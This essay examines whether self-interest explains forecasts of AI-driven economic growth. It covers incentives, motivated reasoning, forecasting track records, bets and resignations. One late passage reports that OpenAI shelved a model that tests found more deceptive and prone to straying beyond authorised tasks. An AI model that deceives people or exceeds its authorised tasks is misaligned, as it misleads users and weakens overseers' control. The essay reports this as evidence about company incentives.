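Most people in this debate hold beliefs that suit them in some way. Acemoglu, for example, could sign "We Must Act Now" without abandoning any of his earlier arguments. Each side tends to attribute the other's beliefs to self-interest. Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* that people whose money and reputations depend on AI's importance exaggerate it, while "researchers with no stake in the AI boom" give a more accurate picture.

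### What each group gains

AI companies have the most obvious incentive. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips can raise the money more easily if investors expect AI to transform the economy. The same expectation helps it recruit staff and get governments' attention. Moll and Imas report that Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only 15 percent a year.

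AI companies' incentives don't all favour bold predictions, though. Forecasts of mass unemployment help politicians who want to stop data centres, and Anthropic's valuation doesn't depend on explosive economic growth. Korinek and colleagues wrote three scenarios for Anthropic's institute, and growth reaches double digits in only one of them. They thank Acemoglu and Moll for comments on a draft.

Investors gain when other people come to share their view, because the price of what they own goes up. ARK Invest, which invests in disruptive technologies, has called 7 percent growth plausible. Harford, who reports this, also advises anyone seeking press coverage to name a big number, so think tanks and newspapers have an incentive too. Investors also accuse others of self-interest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen's charge that some people who warn about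 AI are chief executives hoping that regulation will protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has an interest in light regulation.

Safety organisations can raise money more easily for a danger that seems large and close. If powerful AI were fifty years away, many of their donors would probably give to something else first. Their staff have also built careers around the problem, which makes it hard for them to decide that it is small.

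Incentives can also favor cautious predictions. An economist who wrongly predicts 2.5 percent growth will have made the same mistake as many colleagues, but the reputation of one who wrongly predicts 30 percent may never recover. A critic with a book or a newsletter about AI's failures may lose readers by admitting that AI has improved. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. That may be true, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if customers believe this.

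Hamel and Zanini count reputation as an interest when they criticise AI's promoters. By that standard, nearly all researchers have a stake. Owning no shares in AI doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In their July 2026 essay, Hamel and Zanini wrote that the trends behind AI's rapid progress seemed to be losing momentum. Three months later, OpenAI released full solutions to more than 200 open mathematics problems.

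### Four ways to arrive at a convenient belief

Some people may say things they don't believe. Tangermann's *What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing* describes a 2025 blog post by the technology entrepreneur Anil Dash, who reported that most technical staff considered AI useful but absurdly overhyped and were afraid to say so. This is one person's impression, and it predates the advances of 2026. It also concerns employees who keep quiet, so it doesn't show that the executives making bold predictions are insincere.

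Motivated reasoning is different because the person is sincere. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in her employer reads two studies of AI, one favourable and one not, and looks for mistakes only in the second. After fifty such pairs, she may be much more optimistic than the evidence justifies. An economist known for writing about bottlenecks could become too pessimistic in the same way.

Employees of AI companies can agree about AI because people who already held that view were more likely to join, even if working there changes no one's mind. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 engineers expect AI to transform the economy. If a fifth of them join AI companies, but only one in fifty of the other engineers does, the companies hire 200 believers and 180 others. Believers then make up more than half of these hires, compared with a tenth of all the engineers. Agreement among a thousand employees is therefore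 much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people chosen at random.

Some of today's insiders believed in AI before there was much money in it. Matthews, in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, recalls warning in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that speculative worries about AI were distracting the effective altruism movement. He now says he was obviously wrong. The people he had criticised, including Chris Olah, who went on to Anthropic, made career choices that turned out well. This is good evidence that money didn't create their belief, though people who built their careers on technologies that failed are much less likely to feature in such stories.

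However, AI companies don't hire only believers. Tangermann quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying in 2025 that AI agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. Hamel and Zanini report that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026.

Moll and Imas suggest that the main reason for unrealistic growth forecasts, ahead of any of these, is that people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Programmers can watch AI transform their work within months, but computing and mathematical jobs make up only about 4 percent of US employment. If AI doubled the output of a sector that produced 4 percent of GDP and changed nothing else, GDP would rise once, by about 4 percent. At Anthropic, where staff informally report working about twelve times as fast, a forecast of 10 percent annual growth could easily seem cautious.

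This explanation requires no dishonesty or financial interest. If it is right, insiders should be fairly accurate about AI itself and much less accurate about parts of the economy they rarely see, which people can check. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as a secondary explanation, along with the appeal of elegant growth mathematics.

### Whether economists have tunnel vision

Economists also extrapolate from what they know best, which is usually data about the past. Ferguson thinks technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits, but he accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision of a different sort". Coey objects more specifically that economists base the numbers in their models on past decades, although information from the last three to five years should change them.

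His example is a common formula for the production of ideas:

new ideas = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research effort, Q is the stock of existing ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort produces 41 percent more ideas. If AI helped scientists choose better projects and λ rose to 0.75, the same doubling would produce 68 percent more. AI that could find and combine earlier work might also raise φ. Keeping both exponents at their old values in a model means assuming that AI won't change how research works.

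Some economists told Karger and colleagues that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. The lack of precedent is a good reason to start with low odds, but it doesn't rule out such growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, no economy had sustained growth of 2 percent per person either.

The charge of tunnel vision is fairest against economists who ignore recent progress in AI. It doesn't explain the views of Moll and Imas, who think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, or why economists and AI experts in the survey expected nearly the same progress by 2030. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. On that view, a growth economist who has spent thirty years studying why growth stays near 2 percent would have reason to doubt a forecast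 of 30 percent even without a professional incentive.

### How a technology comes to seem inevitable

Predictions can also lead people to believe that they have no choice. Watters, drawing on the historian David Noble, criticized both AI's promoters and its doomsayers for this. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, trace the idea of inevitable technological acceleration back more than a century.

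In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which people could no longer follow events, was more certain than the technical process behind it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but argued that a faster one always replaces it. In 2021 Sam Altman called the coming progress "unstoppable".

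Sceptics have also chosen curves that proved wrong. The forecaster Theodore Modis believed that most growth follows an S-shape, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use it. Fisher and Severini think both sides often choose a curve first and then treat history as confirming it.

They also describe how a belief in inevitability can help to fulfil itself. If two companies are each convinced that the other will build superhuman AI, neither sees much point in holding back, so both build it faster. The belief is also convenient, because nobody seems responsible for something that was going to happen anyway. This process can attract investment and speed up research, but explosive growth also requires people to buy what AI produces and robots to build what is designed in offices. Companies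 can't bring those about just by competing with one another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to avoid arguing from inevitability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by using surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that in one set of surveys he relied on, only 31 percent of those invited responded, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run. The survey results may therefore have reflected the same belief in inevitability that he was trying not to rely on.

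### How much an interested person's word is worth

Readers commenting on Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argued over whether to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. The industry knows more about future cars than anyone else, but it has reasons to exaggerate. One commenter favored giving its view some weight without deferring to it completely.

Some arithmetic supports that answer. Suppose a reader sees a 20 percent chance that AI will transform the economy, and then an AI executive predicts that it will. If transformation really is coming, the executive would predict it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the executive might still predict it with probability 0.6, because the company needs investors. The reader's new estimate should be:

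(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27%

The table compares this executive with other speakers. The probabilities are invented, and the reader always starts at 20 percent.

| Speaker | Chance of predicting transformation if it is coming | Chance if it isn't | Reader's belief if the speaker predicts transformation | Reader's belief if the speaker predicts none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
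| AI executive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Expert with little at stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Promoter who ignores the evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| Cautious economist | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% | 16% |

The promoter's prediction is worthless as evidence, so it leaves the reader's estimate of the chance of transformation at 20 percent. The promoter's motive would be a reason to lower that estimate only if promoters were more likely to predict transformation when it wasn't coming, which would be strange. Critics who reject a forecast because the forecaster owns shares are mistakenly treating a worthless prediction as evidence against what it predicts.

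A claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. If an AI executive said AI would have little effect, readers should lower their estimate of its effect a great deal. A prediction of transformation should raise that estimate more when it comes from a cautious economist than when it comes from the executive.

Agreement among executives is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten of them independently made the same prediction, the reader's estimate would rise from 20 to about 94 percent, but if they all had the same incentives and had heard the same arguments, the other nine predictions would add hardly anything to the first.

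This arithmetic applies only when readers have to take someone's word. Anyone can run OpenAI's computer-checked proofs through a proof checker, and the result doesn't depend on what OpenAI gains. Economists can also change the assumptions in Epoch AI's GATE model and see how its results change. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement for its guess that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A company can also mislead people with true results by publishing only the flattering ones. So motives are a good reason to ask for missing data, but they can't show that an argument is wrong.

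### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasting records are a better guide than invented probabilities to whether incentives explain bold beliefs about AI. If incentives do explain them, company leaders should have been far too optimistic, and people with less at stake should have been more accurate. Todd (2026) gives the fullest recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

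Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He used his own statements from March 2025, formal forecasts from a panel he joined that August, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario, and company leaders' predictions. He mainly checked whether progress came sooner or later than each group expected.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
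| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
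| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: around 2054 | By October 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the mathematical results, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

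Todd isn't a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that most people's forecasts were too slow helps his case. But he also lists his own errors. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

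Other comparisons support much of his finding. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, to AI results that occurred by 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study of the panel that Todd joined, found that most forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. An Anthropic employee used the company's Claude models to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

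But "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median answers to one survey were mostly accurate. The median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median prediction was 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent.

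The leaders also look much worse when judged by their boldest public claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site chooses the most prominent forecasts and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd's approach is fairer to people who are right about direction but early, but the stricter test is more useful to a company deciding when to replace its staff.

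The *AI 2027* forecasters used the less flattering of two figures for the pace of progress. Averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was a worse measure and instead averaged across types of prediction, which gave about 65 percent. That choice is hard to explain if they mainly want to look good, though it doesn't show they will be right about the rest of the decade.

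The simple version of the incentive explanation therefore fails for recent AI progress, since people further from the industry often made larger mistakes. But the forecasts mostly depend on the same rapid trend, so twenty correct ones are closer to one success than to twenty separate ones. And a promoter who predicts rapid progress every year will look well informed whenever progress is rapid. To tell knowledge from habitual optimism, researchers would also need forecasts from periods when AI progress slowed.

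More importantly, Todd's items are mostly about AI's abilities and the revenue of AI companies. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Because nearly everyone got this right, we can't use it to tell whose long-run growth forecasts to trust.

Some evidence on adoption points the other way. Hamel and Zanini cite a UBS survey in which 84 percent of firms had expected to be using AI "in production at scale" within a year, but by March 2026 only 19 percent were. These firms were buying AI and had no obvious reason to promote it, yet they were far too optimistic about their own organisations. Together with Todd's results, this fits fairly well with Moll and Imas's explanation that people close to AI have judged the technology well, but changing everything around it has been slow. The decisive test, which is of growth itself, has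 not happened yet.

Beliefs have also changed while incentives stayed much the same. The superforecasters in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* raised their expectations of AI's impact without any new financial reason to do so, most likely because they noticed what AI could do.

### Beliefs that cost something

People who risk money on a belief probably mean it. In the August 2026 wager on US growth, William MacAskill risked $10,000 of his own money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specifies that if he wins, Moll will pay $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity, so MacAskill can lose money but not gain any. On the other side, Andrew Ho risks $200,000 to win $50,000. These stakes are good evidence that both sides are sincere, although a public bet also brings attention, and nobody has put the money in escrow.

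The bet is also limited evidence of MacAskill's confidence in fast growth, since at those odds he only needs to think it somewhat more than 20 percent likely. The threshold may be a little higher, because if growth did explode, the charity would receive the money in a much richer world, where $40,000 might matter less.

Resignations can cost far more than $10,000. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, over fears about AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports says that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and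 slows down when necessary.

These warnings are difficult to dismiss as marketing, since the people who gave them were leaving the companies that would benefit. But people who resign may keep shares they have already earned, and they may gain an audience or a job at a safety organisation. They can also be sincere and wrong. Hinton has said that AI's optimists and pessimists differ mostly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". If the most worried staff resign, a later survey of the company will find less worry even though nobody there has become more confident.

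OpenAI accepted a commercial cost when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says safety chief Saachi Jain explained that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This is some evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests seriously, because a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales might have released the model anyway. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so the decision could also have protected future sales. The decision is very little evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders sincerely expect explosive growth, and no evidence of whether such growth will happen.

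Bond investors risk far more money than anyone in the wager. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term interest rates fell after major AI announcements and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on corporate and inflation-protected bonds also fell, and the falls were large compared with the market's usual reaction to Federal Reserve meetings. If the announcements had convinced investors that rapid growth was coming, rates should have risen. Investors may have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about an extreme outcome, but bond prices alone are not enough to tell which. Investors had plenty of reason to be accurate, but so did the superforecasters who underestimated AI.
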